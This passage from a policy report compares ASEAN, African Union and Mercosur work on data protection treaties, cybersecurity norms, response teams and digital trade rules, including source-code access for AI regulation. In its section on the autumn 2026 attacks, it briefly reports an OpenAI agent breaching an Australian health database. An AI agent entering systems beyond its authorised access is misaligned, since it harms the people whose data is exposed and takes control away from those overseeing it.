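These explanations leave out how little a government gained by joining. The African free trade agreement opened markets, and the Budapest Convention helps with investigations. But a state that ratified the Malabo Convention took on duties it could have written into its own law anyway, and before June 2023 the other parties did not owe it the same duties in return. The treaty could stall without any government opposing it, because no ministry would suffer if ratification waited another year.

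### What ratification changed

Twelve of the 16 parties already had a general data protection law when they deposited their ratifications. Zambia passed its law in March 2021, the same month it deposited its ratification, and Rwanda passed its law about two years after depositing. These two laws are the most likely to have resulted from ratification, although some of the twelve may also have legislated in order to join. Togo, for example, signed the convention in April 2019, passed a data protection law that October and ratified two years later.

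Namibia deposited its ratification in February 2019 and Mozambique did so in January 2020, so the convention has required both to have a legal framework and an authority since June 2023. But both still have only draft laws. No other party is known to have complained.

Kenya, by contrast, is not a member, but it has a data protection law and has penalised companies under its own rules. Nigeria and South Africa, which have only signed the convention, have done the same. Liberia had not signed by July 2024, but its president approved a cybercrime act and a data protection act in August 2026, according to allAfrica's *Liberia* (2026).

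A rough count across the continent gives a similar picture. Fourteen of the 16 parties, or 88%, have a general data protection law. CIPIT's total of 44 countries with such laws implies that 30 of the other 39 African Union members, or 77%, have one too. Among 16 parties, that gap amounts to fewer than two countries, and it could easily reflect the kind of government that ratifies rather than the treaty's effect.

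Senegal, the first party, and Kenya both face complaints that data protection regulators lack resources. On 7 September 2026, the head of the Senegalese parliament's law committee, Abdoulaye Tall, called for Africa's data protection authorities to get more means to act, according to allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026). The next day, Naliaka reported that the Kenyan brief proposed letting the national regulator keep a share of the fines it imposes, because it depends too heavily on the treasury. Article 11 obliges Senegal to fund its authority properly and places no such duty on Kenya, but the obligation does not itself provide the money to pay inspectors.

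Police have also cooperated without the treaty. allAfrica's *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026) describes an operation that INTERPOL ran with 18 African countries and the United Kingdom between June and August 2025, which led to 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million. The article does not dismiss treaties, since investigators still need lawful powers and admissible evidence, but it recommends measuring cooperation by what institutions accomplish together. It proposes a regular continental exercise in which police, banks, phone companies and response teams would practise handling a cyberattack.

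### Proposals to amend it, including for AI

Calls for revision began before the convention was in force. In May 2023, powerlaw.africa's *African Union* (2023) suggested measures including guidelines on implementation, safeguards for AI, a model law and regional bodies to monitor compliance. In 2025, Droitnumerique.cd asked whether a text from 2014 could cope with AI and connected devices. The Kenyan brief lists the absence of AI rules, cross-border enforcement and rights safeguards among the convention's gaps, but argues that they are a reason to join, because a party can propose amendments to fill them.

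The brief describes the amendment procedure correctly. Under Article 37, only a party can propose an amendment, but the Assembly of all AU members adopts it. Nigeria and South Africa, which are not parties, could therefore vote on an AI amendment but not propose one.

Parties could address some uses of AI without amending the convention. Its article on automated decisions already covers some uses of AI in lending or hiring, and its article on independent testing could cover AI products if national regulations included them. Guidelines could explain how to apply both articles. Data protection authorities are already working together informally, and representatives of 24 African countries adopted a joint plan for 2026 to 2030 in Abidjan in May 2026 (Njoya, 2026, *African Privacy Regulators Target AI and Cybersecurity*). That is more countries than have ratified the convention. Duties aimed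 specifically at frontier AI developers, such as reporting dangerous capabilities, would need new law.

Amending the convention to cover AI would be slow. Under Article 37, amendments enter into force by the same rule as the convention did, so 15 governments, nearly all of the present parties, would have to ratify the change. If the Assembly adopted an AI amendment in February 2027 and governments took as long to ratify it as they took with the convention, it would take effect in January 2036.

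## The record on cybersecurity: voluntary norms, response teams and shared positions

The Malabo Convention required governments to change their laws, and most did not join. Most of the blocs' other cybersecurity work requires much less, such as endorsing a statement of principle or naming a contact whom other governments can call during an attack, and far more governments have agreed to it. This work is the closest precedent for sharing reports of AI incidents, which would probably go to the same national response teams (CERTs) that handle cyberattacks.

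### ASEAN and the eleven UN norms

In 2015 a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on eleven voluntary, non-binding norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that a state should not knowingly let its territory be used for internationally wrongful acts carried out through computers. Under this norm, if Malaysia told Thailand that a foreign army was using servers in Bangkok to shut down a Malaysian power station, Thailand should investigate and try to stop the attack. Under another norm, states should respond when a country whose critical infrastructure is under attack requests help (RSIS, 2018), so Malaysia could also ask for the servers' records.

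ASEAN adopted the norms after UN experts failed in 2017 to agree on how to implement them. In April 2018 the bloc's leaders issued a statement recognising the need for a set of "common, voluntary and nonbinding norms". That September, the ministers responsible for cybersecurity subscribed in principle to the UN's eleven norms. ASEAN was the first regional organisation to do so, according to *After the Checklist*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network.

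The members did not finish a checklist for putting the norms into practice until late 2024. The checklist (ASEAN, 2025) suggests separate steps for policy officials, response teams, engineers, lawyers and diplomats. If an attack seems to come from another country, the victim should notify that country's government, which should acknowledge the message and make every reasonable effort to help establish what happened. The checklist adds that acknowledging a notice does not mean agreeing with it, which is useful because an official might otherwise avoid replying for fear of seeming to admit guilt. But states "do not need to implement all steps" and can choose among them based on their priorities and capacities.

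Little public evidence shows that any member has changed its conduct because of the norms. The best candidate is Singapore, which in July 2025 named a hacking group, UNC3886, that was attacking its critical infrastructure. It did not name a state, although the security company Mandiant had linked the group to China. APLN sees Singapore as increasingly willing to attribute attacks. But Singapore has one of the region's strongest cyber agencies and was a leading promoter of the norms, so it might well have named the group without them.

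Some members have also raided online scam compounds, a much larger change in how they police computer crime on their territory, but outside pressure explains the raids better than the voluntary norms do. Thailand cut electricity to Myanmar border towns in February 2025, the United States imposed sanctions on a large Cambodian business group that October, and China had pressed all the governments concerned for years. The norm on misuse of territory may not apply, because fraud by a private gang is not obviously an internationally wrongful act.

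A case from December 2020 suggests that the norms can do little when one member suspects another. Facebook linked the hacking group APT32 to a technology company in Viet Nam and listed the governments of Laos and Cambodia among the group's targets. The company denied the link, and Facebook did not accuse the Vietnamese state. No ASEAN body is known to have examined the allegation. Even if one had confirmed it, members could have disagreed about whether the norms forbid ordinary spying.

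APLN argues that ASEAN needs a shared way to establish who carried out an attack, and proposes that willing members start by pooling forensic skills and investigating criminals rather than states. RSIS's *Southeast Asia’s Cybersecurity Trajectory Beyond the UN OEWG* (2025) is more positive and credits the region with considerable progress, though it too lists further work on the checklist as a priority. The two assessments are compatible because ASEAN's officials now have a much clearer idea of what a responsible government would do, but ASEAN imposes no consequences on governments that act otherwise.

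### The regional response team

ASEAN's regional CERT opened in Singapore on 16 October 2024, after about four years of talks. The members had agreed on its functions early but still needed someone to fund it. In August 2023, Singapore proposed that one member host the team and offered to do so at its own expense (Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, *Singapore Moves Ahead to Establish the ASEAN Regional CERT*). It committed up to US$10.1 million over up to ten years (US-ASEAN Business Council, *ASEAN Regional CERT Launched in Singapore*, 2024). That is about a million dollars a year, or roughly 5% of the ASEAN Secretariat's annual budget.

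A task force drawn from the member states guides ASEAN's regional emergency response team. Malaysia was the first coordinator, and the post rotates every two years, according to The Star's *Asean emergency response team aims to counter regional threats* (2024). The national CERTs keep their own staff and still handle incidents themselves, so a company under attack in Vientiane would call the Lao national team. A draft ASEAN strategy gives the regional team eight functions, including keeping a list of contacts, running exercises and training, and raising public awareness. None of the eight is to investigate or stop an attack, so the name "response team" is misleading.

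The regional CERT can share only what the national teams choose to send. Its information-sharing channel, commissioned in May 2025, carries threat warnings, technical discussions and arrangements for exercises. Participants first used it in a drill that simulated attacks on the devices connecting an organisation's network to the internet, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CERTs from ASEAN Member States Gather in Singapore for the First Time*. National teams had practised together in drills since 2006, and the channel gave them a permanent way to share information. It is hard to tell whether they also use it to disclose their own serious incidents, because such exchanges are normally confidential.

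An AI incident channel could use the same design. It would need one member willing to fund it and a technical team in each country, but no treaty. However, the most important reports would have to come from American and Chinese AI companies, which do not belong to the network.

### The African common position on international law

The AU's leaders were more ambitious at their February 2024 summit, where they agreed on a common position on how international law applies in cyberspace. The AU's Peace and Security Council, its standing body on conflicts, led the work, according to Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024). The position confirms that existing rules, such as the UN Charter's ban on the use of force, cover what states do with computers.

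The AU position also addresses a dispute among international lawyers over whether a government violates another state's sovereignty by breaking into a computer on its territory without damaging anything. The United Kingdom does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that such an intrusion could break. Several other governments accept the rule but would require some minimum of harm. The AU position treats any unauthorised access by a state as unlawful, however small the effect. This suits countries that are more often targets of foreign intelligence agencies than rivals to them. African leaders had a recent example. In 2018, Le Monde reported that data from the AU's Chinese-built headquarters had gone to servers in Shanghai every night for five years, which China denied.

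Fifty-five states reached this position in about fifteen months. In November 2022 the Council asked the AU Commission on International Law, a group of independent jurists, to draft it. One of the Commission's members, the Egyptian lawyer Mohamed Helal, led the drafting while governments sent officials to training sessions and commented on the text. The training was important because few African governments had published a view on the subject, so many delegations had no established position to defend. The 15-member Council approved the text in January 2024 and the Assembly endorsed it the following month, with no need for parliaments to ratify it.

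In the UN talks, the AU position put 55 states on record at once, when only about 30 governments had published detailed positions of their own. The European Union adopted a common declaration nine months later. But the UN working group's final report in July 2025 did not settle the dispute over sovereignty, and it is hard to name a government outside Africa that changed its mind. The AU gained a text that African diplomats can cite in later negotiations. That is a real achievement for a bloc whose stated aims include promoting common African positions, though it required fairly little of its members.

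### Who has joined the UN cybercrime convention

The same governments could not agree on a common position on the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which they were negotiating at about the same time. The convention requires its parties to outlaw a list of computer crimes and help each other collect electronic evidence. An Algerian diplomat chaired the talks, and Nigeria and Egypt provided vice-chairs. An "African Group" tried to present a united stance, but Chatham House notes that it did not represent the AU's position. Egypt, for example, wanted the treaty to cover blackmail, while Nigeria wanted it to cover cyberstalking and tampering with cash machines.

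A strict rule on sovereignty mainly restrains foreign intelligence agencies, while a cybercrime treaty affects what a country's own police may search and what its courts may punish. African governments already had conflicting laws on these searches and punishments. They also had different outside partners. Many supported Russia's proposals, according to Chatham House, while others preferred to work with Western countries.

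The table shows where the members stood on 25 September 2026, according to the *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* page in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database.

| Bloc | Ratified | Signed only | Not signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | Viet Nam | Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Philippines, Thailand, Timor-Leste | Myanmar, Singapore |
| African Union | None | Algeria, Angola, Botswana, Burkina Faso, Côte d'Ivoire, Democratic Republic of Congo, Djibouti, Egypt, Gabon, Ghana, Guinea-Bissau, Libya, Madagascar, Mali, Mauritius, Morocco, Mozambique, Namibia, Nigeria, Rwanda, South Africa, Tanzania, Togo, Uganda, Zimbabwe | The other 30 members |
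| Mercosur | None | Brazil, Uruguay | Argentina, Bolivia, Paraguay |

In total, 36 of the 71 states had signed and one had ratified. Governments can sign until 31 December 2026, according to UNODC, the UN office responsible for the convention. *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (Propp, 2026) reports 96 signatories worldwide on 4 December, one more than the Dutch list, so the table may omit a late signer. The convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force and has three.

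Ceremonies evidently encourage governments to sign. Thirty of the 36 signed at the two-day opening event in Hanoi in October 2025, and another four signed in New York in September 2026, during the week leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly. This fits Arnold's argument about Mercosur, that governments value the publicity of signing more than the work that follows. Viet Nam had prestige at stake as host of the Hanoi ceremony, which may help explain why it ratified the convention within six months. But it declared that the convention would not apply directly in its law, and that it would extradite suspects under it only to parties that also treat the convention as a basis for extradition.

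Three large African states that never signed the Malabo Convention, Algeria, Egypt and Morocco, have signed the UN one. Several African governments cited Malabo's inadequacy as a reason to support the newer treaty. These three states were therefore not avoiding cyber treaties in general, although signing is easy and none of them has yet ratified the UN convention. Signing is also a poor guide to how well a state handles cybercrime. Singapore, for example, pays for ASEAN's regional CERT but has not signed the UN convention.

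### Mercosur after the 2013 spying scandal

Mercosur's work on cybersecurity began as a response to American surveillance. In early July 2013 the Brazilian newspaper O Globo reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that American agencies had collected Brazilians' calls and emails. On 12 July the bloc's presidents met in Montevideo and adopted a decision rejecting American espionage in the region. Their foreign ministers took the complaint to the UN Secretary-General in August. Brazil then went further with Germany than with its Mercosur partners, and the two countries sponsored the resolution on digital privacy that the General Assembly adopted that December.

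Officials tried to turn the protest into practical cooperation. MERCOSUR's *Anexo V Resultados Reunion de Autoridades* records plans for electronic signatures and encryption, joint procedures against computer crime and incidents, and a permanent working group. In 2014 the members created a regular meeting of authorities on privacy and the security of information and technological infrastructure (usually called RAPRISIT, its Spanish acronym). It was to propose common policies, according to EU Cyber Direct's *MERCOSUR establishment of information security body*.

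RAPRISIT has left little public record, and no common policy in force can readily be traced to it. Some of its work may survive only in minutes, since Mercosur publicises its summits far more than its technical meetings. A dedicated cybersecurity commission may also exist without much public record, but if so, it has not become a visible source of rules or warnings. The presidents returned to the subject on 6 December 2022 with MERCOSUR's *Declaración Especial sobre Ciberdelincuencia* (2022), which recognised that new technologies create opportunities for criminals. Since then, the telecommunications commission has approved its draft recommendation on a cybersecurity guide.

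Mercosur's members rely more on agreements that were not designed for cybersecurity. Deluca and del Carril explain in *Cooperación internacional en materia penal en el MERCOSUR* (2017) that the bloc has no common criminal law and relies on rules for cooperation between national authorities. A prosecutor in Buenos Aires who needs a suspect's computer records from São Paulo can request them under a 1996 protocol on legal assistance. Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay have also joined the Budapest Convention. The members' response teams can share warnings about attacks through a network run by the Organization of American States, which is based in Washington and includes the United States, even though their governments protested against American spying in 2013. Access to this network probably reduced the need for a Mercosur one.

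### What the cybersecurity scores miss

The International Telecommunication Union's Global Cybersecurity Index offers a rough comparison of the blocs. It scores each country out of 20 in each of five areas: law, technical measures, organisation, training and cooperation. Governments answer a questionnaire and supply evidence. The fifth edition, published in 2024, placed countries with at least 95 points in its top tier.

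| Bloc | Members | In the index's top tier | With a national CERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASEAN | 11 | 5 | At least 10 |
| African Union | 55 | 7 | Probably 30 to 40 |
| Mercosur | 5 | 1 | 5 |

The ASEAN members in the top tier are Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Viet Nam. The African countries are Egypt, Ghana, Kenya, Mauritius, Morocco, Rwanda and Tanzania. Brazil is the only Mercosur member. The African CERT figure is a range because it is hard to tell a working team from one that exists mainly in a decree.

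These scores measure preparation. The ITU's guide to the index calls legislation a fundamental measure because it gives everyone common rules, but a country can earn points for a law that its police rarely use. In June 2024 a ransomware attack on a national data centre in Indonesia disrupted more than 200 government agencies, and most of the data had no backup. The index put Indonesia in its top tier three months later. It would be more useful to know how quickly each national team answers a foreign warning and how long ministries take to fix a serious flaw, but there are no comparable public figures for the 71 states.

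The index also cannot show whether a regional body improved its members' cybersecurity. Three of the seven African leaders, Ghana, Mauritius and Rwanda, are parties to the Malabo Convention. Parties are more likely than other African Union members to be leaders, but the numbers are too small to support a conclusion. Joining an international agreement can itself earn points for cooperation, so a bloc could raise its members' scores without improving their security.

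### Regional bodies and the AI-assisted attacks of autumn 2026

These arrangements faced an early test in autumn 2026, and the visible responses came mostly from national governments. In October, Indonesia's cybersecurity agency urged organisations to strengthen their defences against PHP2Shell, a flaw that threatened websites worldwide. Agencies in several countries, including Singapore, took sites offline while they fixed the flaw (Juwita, 2026, *Cybersecurity agency urges stronger defenses as AI exposes new vulnerabilities*). In November, Thailand's National Security Council reported daily attempts to break into government agencies, banks and public utilities. The attackers were using AI to find weaknesses, according to The Star's *Thailand faces daily cyberattacks as AI helps hackers exploit system weaknesses* (2026).

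The most direct approach to AI developers was also made outside ASEAN's formal structures. *S'pore asks AI firms for full transparency after Australian government hack* (Chee, 2026) reports that Singapore and other governments asked the major AI companies for full and immediate disclosure after an OpenAI agent breached an Australian health database. *Singapore International Cyber Week* (Ng, 2026) reports that countries made the request at a closed-door meeting held alongside the conference. ASEAN's ministers had launched their regional CERT during the same annual event two years earlier.

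The regional CERT may still have helped, since response teams often exchange technical details in private and a warning that prevents an attack rarely makes the news. But if the team issued a public alert, it attracted far less attention than the national ones. The AU and Mercosur run no comparable team, so a ministry in Lusaka or Asunción would have had to rely on its national CERT, its software suppliers and any foreign contacts it already had.

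## The record on digital trade agreements: when these blocs accept binding rules

Each of the three blocs has put its most binding digital rules into a trade agreement. ASEAN members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA) in November 2026. The treaty also covers cybersecurity, and trade officials negotiated it while ASEAN's cybersecurity officials were writing a checklist that no government had to follow. The AU's protocol on digital trade is part of the African free trade agreement, and Mercosur's four founders signed an agreement on electronic commerce in April 2021.

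How strictly a digital trade agreement binds governments depends largely on its verbs. "Shall" creates a duty, while "shall endeavour to" creates only a duty to try, and it is very hard to prove that a government has not tried. The African Union's *AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade* uses both in the same article. Each party "shall adopt or maintain a legal framework" for personal data, but need only "endeavour to" establish an authority to enforce it. The six or seven African states with a data protection law but no working authority would therefore already comply.

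| | ASEAN (DEFA) | African protocol | Mercosur agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data flows | Common rules, exceptions likely | "Shall" allow, with exceptions | Must allow, with exceptions |
| Personal data | Covered | "Shall" have a law | Must have a law |
| Cybersecurity | Cooperation | "Shall" have measures; "endeavour" to cooperate | Cooperation |
| Source code | Protected, exceptions unclear | "Shall not require", with exceptions | No clause |
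| AI | Covered, probably as cooperation | "Shall, as appropriate" develop frameworks | No clause |
| Extra time for poorer members | Members may join projects later | None; five years for everyone | None apparent |
| Disputes | Probably ASEAN's own procedure | Free trade area's panels | Mercosur arbitration |
| Status | Due to take effect in May 2027 | Needs 22 ratifications, apparently not reached | Needs two; current number uncertain |

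### ASEAN's agreement

Talks on DEFA opened in September 2023. On 7 May 2026 ASEAN's economic ministers told their senior officials to resolve the remaining issues, and the officials finished three weeks later, according to ASEAN (2026). The ministers signed the agreement in Manila on 14 November. *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that the agreement is legally binding, replaces a 2019 agreement on electronic commerce and enters into force 180 days after signing, on 13 May 2027.

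The fixed date is a considerable improvement on the 2019 agreement, which could not start until every member had ratified it, a process that took almost three years. DEFA may still not bind all eleven members on the first day. Before the talks ended, a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld that each country would put the text through domestic approval and that the Philippines would have to ratify it. Earlier ASEAN trade agreements have started on a fixed date and let a member with unfinished procedures join later, and DEFA may well do the same.

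Outsiders have had difficulty judging what the members promised. The full text was still not public in June 2026, according to techUK's *ASEAN concludes the Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)*, and in September civil society groups were urging ASEAN to release it (Liang (2026), in *Civil society groups question ASEAN's digital economy pact*). The official summaries list subjects but do not say what members agreed to do about them. A client note from a regional law firm, Rajah & Tann Asia's *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (2026), names AI and source-code protection among the subjects but gives no wording for either.

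The most detailed forecast of the agreement's contents is *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026), which Japan's trade promotion agency, JETRO, wrote in November 2025. JETRO expected the AI provisions to set up cooperation and the sharing of good practice, without binding obligations. It expected the data rules to resemble those of the Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP), a trade agreement between ASEAN and five of its neighbours. RCEP lets a government restrict data transfers for a legitimate public policy and decide for itself whether the restriction is necessary. JETRO thought the poorer members would need transition periods of five to ten years.

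Parts of this forecast were wrong. JETRO expected DEFA to take effect in late 2027 or 2028, and said the source-code protection was copied from RCEP, which contains only a promise to discuss source code. The forecast about AI is more convincing because most members have no AI law to build a binding rule on, and ASEAN's AI guides are voluntary.

Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, has confirmed that members will move at different speeds. Countries that are ready can start a project, such as allowing data to cross borders in one industry, and others can join later. Gan said this would let ASEAN progress faster than its slowest member. Members also kept the freedom to set some of their own policies. Indonesia, for example, kept the right to require customs declarations for digital imports, according to techUK.

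If one member broke the agreement, another could probably use ASEAN's dispute procedure for economic agreements, which no member has used so far. Negotiators can exclude sensitive subjects from such procedures, as RCEP's negotiators did with the entire chapter on electronic commerce.

### The African protocol and its annexes

The African protocol is public, so anyone can check its verbs. The AU Assembly adopted it on 18 February 2024.

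Under Article 20, parties "shall" allow data to cross borders for digital trade, and Article 22 forbids them to require another party's companies to keep their computers in the country. A government can depart from both rules to pursue a legitimate public policy or protect essential security interests, but its restrictions must not be "greater than are necessary". This test is stricter than the RCEP exception because a panel could decide that a restriction went too far. Rwanda's 2021 data protection law requires organisations to store personal data in Rwanda unless the regulator permits otherwise. If Rwanda joined the protocol and a Kenyan payments company objected, Rwanda might have to show that a less restrictive rule would protect people less well.

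The cybersecurity article is also firmer than most of the blocs' earlier work. Each party "shall require enterprises within its jurisdiction" to use best practices against cyber risks, including in detecting and recovering from incidents. The article does not require them to report those incidents to anyone. It is weaker on cooperation between governments, which "shall endeavour to" work together, including by using joint mechanisms to address incidents swiftly.

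The protocol is much looser on AI. It refers to "emerging and advanced technologies" and provides that parties "shall, as appropriate, develop governance frameworks" for their safe and responsible use. A government could therefore comply by doing nothing if it thought no framework was appropriate yet. An annex covers these technologies, including AI, in more detail, according to Biometric Update's *AU protocol on digital trade expected to boost DPI in Africa*.

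The eight annexes contain much of what matters, including the acceptable reasons for restricting data transfers. Kugler (2024), in *The AfCFTA Digital Protocol*, described all eight as still under negotiation eight months after leaders adopted the main text. Leaders adopted the annexes in February 2025, so they agreed to a set of rules a year before they agreed on many of the exceptions. Makumbirofa, in *Trade, secrecy and loss*, criticises the secrecy of the negotiations, much as civil society groups in Southeast Asia criticised DEFA's.

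The protocol needs 22 ratifications and does not appear to have them. The free trade agreement reached 22 in little more than a year, whereas the protocol has been open for almost three. Governments had some reason to wait for the annexes, but those have been ready since early 2025. Once the protocol is in force, its parties have five years to align their laws with it. If the twenty-second government ratified at the end of 2027, national laws would not have to comply until early 2033. The poorest parties get the same five years as South Africa, plus a general promise of technical assistance.

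A government can take a dispute over the protocol to a panel under the free trade agreement, but companies and citizens cannot. As in ASEAN, no member is known to have brought a case.

### Mercosur's agreement

Mercosur's agreement on electronic commerce is shorter and older. Its members agreed not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions between them and to accept certain electronic signatures. They must have personal data laws. They must also allow data to cross borders for business and cannot require companies to use local servers, though both of these rules have exceptions for legitimate public policies. The Spanish text states these duties in the future tense, the usual equivalent of "shall" in English.

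The Mercosur agreement has no clause on source code or AI, and its cybersecurity provisions concern cooperation. Mercosur's founding members finished it before ChatGPT existed, but timing alone does not explain the lack of a source-code rule, since several Pacific countries had accepted one by 2018. Disputes go to Mercosur's usual arbitration.

Like the roaming agreement, it takes effect after two ratifications and binds only the states that have ratified it. The four signatures from 2021 therefore do not show that all four states are bound. Bolivia was not yet a full member and did not sign.

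The requirement to have a personal data law changed little, because only Paraguay lacked one, and Paraguay took more than four years after signing to pass it. The requirements on data transfers may matter more in the long run.

### Source code and the inspection of AI models

Source code is the instructions programmers write for a computer. Companies usually treat it as a trade secret, and exporters fear that a government might demand it as a condition of entering a market and then pass it to a local competitor. A source-code clause forbids such demands. But a regulator may need the same code to check whether a program discriminates, leaks data or is unsafe.

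Mahusin and Prilliadi (2025), in *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA*, distinguish access to source code before a product goes on sale from access afterwards. A medical regulator might examine the software in an insulin pump before approving it, or a court might order an examination after the pump injured someone. The paper also separates access from disclosure, since officials can examine code in a secure room without publishing it. Southeast Asian governments already provide for both access and disclosure. Indonesia requires companies that write custom software for public bodies to supply the code or leave it with a third party. Malaysian investigators can obtain code with a magistrate's warrant, and Thai agencies may disclose a trade secret when public health or safety requires it.

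Trade agreements vary in how much access to source code they leave regulators. The trans-Pacific pact CPTPP, which Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Viet Nam have joined, bans governments from compelling access to the code of mass-market software. They can require changes to make the code comply with the law, but the pact does not explicitly guarantee that they can see it. Singapore's agreements with Australia, Britain and South Korea allow access for investigations and court cases, and its agreement with the EU also allows it for checks before sale. Mahusin and Prilliadi urged DEFA's negotiators to permit access for all these purposes. *ASEAN Civil Society Urges Transparency and Public Engagement*, a civil society statement from the Consumers Association of Penang, asked that governments keep the power to audit source code and algorithms. The official summaries do not show whether the negotiators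 agreed.

Article 24 of the African protocol bars governments from requiring access to source code, or to any "algorithm expressed in that source code", as a condition of sale. A regulator can still demand the code for a "specific investigation, inspection, examination, audit, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". This exception covers most action after something has gone wrong. A rule requiring every developer to submit its code before launch is less clearly a "specific" examination. A government planning such a rule would have to rely on the further public-interest reasons in the annex on source code.

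The Conversation's *Digital trade protocol for Africa* warned that the ban might limit governments' ability to regulate AI. The risk is real but smaller than the warning suggests, partly because the ban covers only software owned by a person "of another State Party", which the protocol defines as one with substantial business operations in a member state. A model owned by a parent company in California would normally not be covered. The company might try to qualify by transferring ownership to a subsidiary in Nairobi, but few developers would move their most valuable property for that purpose. The protocol also excludes government procurement, so a health ministry could still require access to the code when buying an AI system.

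The problem is smaller still for language models, because their behaviour depends mostly on parameters that nobody wrote as instructions. Those parameters probably do not count as an algorithm expressed in source code, although no trade tribunal has ruled on this. Testers can also learn a lot about whether a model will help with a cyberattack by giving it tasks, without seeing any code. Source code matters more when a regulator wants to verify how a company trained a model, or whether the filter that blocks dangerous requests works as the company claims.

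The exception therefore resolves most of the objection for investigations but much less of it for frontier AI, where a government might want to inspect a model before anyone can use it. A right of access is also of little use to a regulator with no staff who can read the code, so Mahusin and Prilliadi recommend investing in enforcement capacity as well as getting the wording right.

### American trade deals

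The United States once led the campaign for source-code clauses, but in 2023 it withdrew its own proposal for one at the WTO. Two years later, under President Donald Trump, it was asking for similar protection in bilateral deals. Malaysia and Cambodia signed trade agreements with the United States in October 2025, and Argentina and Indonesia did so in February 2026, all seeking relief from American tariffs.

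Malaysia promised not to require American companies to hand over source code or other technology as a condition of doing business. It also agreed to consult the United States before entering a digital trade agreement with another country that would jeopardise essential American interests. Cambodia, a much smaller market, accepted commitments on digital taxes and the treatment of American services. Indonesia and Argentina agreed to recognise the United States as a country that protects personal data adequately, which would make it easier for American companies to transfer that data to the United States.

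These promises can conflict with regional and European arrangements. In a July 2025 joint statement with the United States, Indonesia said it would suspend import declarations for digital products, a requirement it kept the right to impose under DEFA. Argentina risks a conflict with the EU, whose current adequacy decision for the United States covers only American companies that have joined a certification scheme. If Argentina recognised the whole United States as adequate, Europeans' data could pass through Argentina to a company outside the scheme, which would give the European Commission a reason to question Argentina's own adequacy decision.

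None of the four agreements took effect on signature, because each requires the two governments to complete their domestic procedures and notify each other. On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed, the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind most of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling weakened the threat that had led the four governments to negotiate, though Washington has other legal grounds for tariffs. The status of the agreements has been unsettled since then, and their digital clauses are best treated as promises until both governments confirm that they are in force.

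The American clauses protect the companies that develop frontier AI, so they could constrain governments' AI safety rules more than the regional agreements do. The African protocol's ban on requiring source code would rarely help an American developer, but Malaysia's promise to the United States was written for American companies. If that promise took effect, a Malaysian regulator that required source code before allowing a model on sale could expect the US government to object, and Malaysia could face higher tariffs.

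African governments may face similar requests. The Conversation's article mentions that trade talks between the United States and Kenya could have unintended consequences. The protocol lets its parties make deals with outsiders as long as these do not frustrate its objectives, but requires them to offer the same advantages to other African parties on a reciprocal basis. Kenya could therefore have to extend a concession it made to the United States to companies from other African parties.

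### Shared gains or prior agreement

One explanation for these binding texts is that trade produces gains members can share and measure. CSIS Indonesia reports an estimate that incompatible digital rules cost businesses in ASEAN $15 billion to $20 billion a year. ASEAN's statement cites studies projecting that DEFA will double the region's digital economy to $2 trillion by 2030. Ministers can cite such figures in speeches, and exporters have a reason to complain if the agreement lapses. The head of the Singapore Business Federation, Kok Ping Soon, has already said that companies will judge DEFA by what they experience "on the ground".

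The figures themselves are weak. According to the Consumers Association of Penang, a key reference for the negotiators was a study by the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group. A more recent industry report, cited by Cepeda, puts the region's digital economy at $368 billion in 2026 and expects it to pass $1 trillion only by 2035. Reaching $2 trillion by 2030 would require growth of more than 50% a year. The reports may define the digital economy differently, but the gap is too large to ignore. Ladan (2026), in *The Legal and Operational Architecture of the AfCFTA Protocol on Digital Trade*, similarly describes the African protocol as unlocking a $3.5 trillion market. That is roughly the size of Africa's entire economy, so it is little guide to what the protocol would add.

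Inaccurate estimates can still persuade governments to finish a treaty. But African governments have ratified the protocol more slowly than they ratified the free trade agreement, which suggests that the prospect of gains is not enough. The benefit of compatible data rules is harder for a trader to see than the value of a lower tariff on cement, and it may go mostly to large companies that already operate in several countries.

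The other explanation is that these texts bind governments only where they already agreed. The wording supports this, since duties are firmest on subjects few people oppose, such as electronic signatures and contracts, and softer on data protection authorities, joint responses to incidents and AI. Four of ASEAN's members had already accepted a source-code ban in the CPTPP, and three of Mercosur's four founders had data protection laws before they promised to have them. DEFA lets governments that disagree about a project stay out of it.

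These treaties do more than record prior agreement. They make it harder for a government to reverse course, and they also bind its successors. The African limits on local storage rules would also require some states, if they ratify, to justify or amend existing laws. On balance, prior agreement explains the treaties' contents better than the expected gains do, but those gains help explain why ministers gave trade officials a deadline and the authority to meet it.

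An AI safety rule would have neither advantage at first, since few members have an AI law and no exporter earns more because a developer reports an incident. Its supporters could try to link it to something businesses want, such as a single safety test that several countries accept. Even then, governments might agree to the test but reserve the right to ignore the result. Better evidence of how much trade rules can constrain governments will come once a member has to repeal a law to comply with DEFA or the African protocol.

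## How to score the record and explain the differences

The East African roaming deal multiplied phone traffic within months. Mercosur's more ambitious agreement had not ended roaming charges six years after ministers signed it. Neighbouring governments with working telecommunications regulators made both agreements. Scoring the cases on the same measures makes such differences easier to see and helps us avoid basing a theory on the first example that comes to mind.

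### Five measures

1. Years from adoption to legal effect. Count from the day governments adopted the text to the day it first bound any of them. A text that creates no legal duty never gets this far, however many governments follow it.

2. Share of members bound. Divide the number of states with a legal duty by the number of members. Signatures do not count.

3. A body with powers. This means a regulator, court or tribunal that can order someone to comply. A secretariat that can only ask for reports does not qualify.

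4. A documented act of enforcement. Look for a ruling, fine or order against someone who broke the regional rule. A penalty that rests on national law alone does not count.

5. A measurable outcome. Look for a change in prices, equipment, laws or conduct, and compare it with countries outside the rule where possible.

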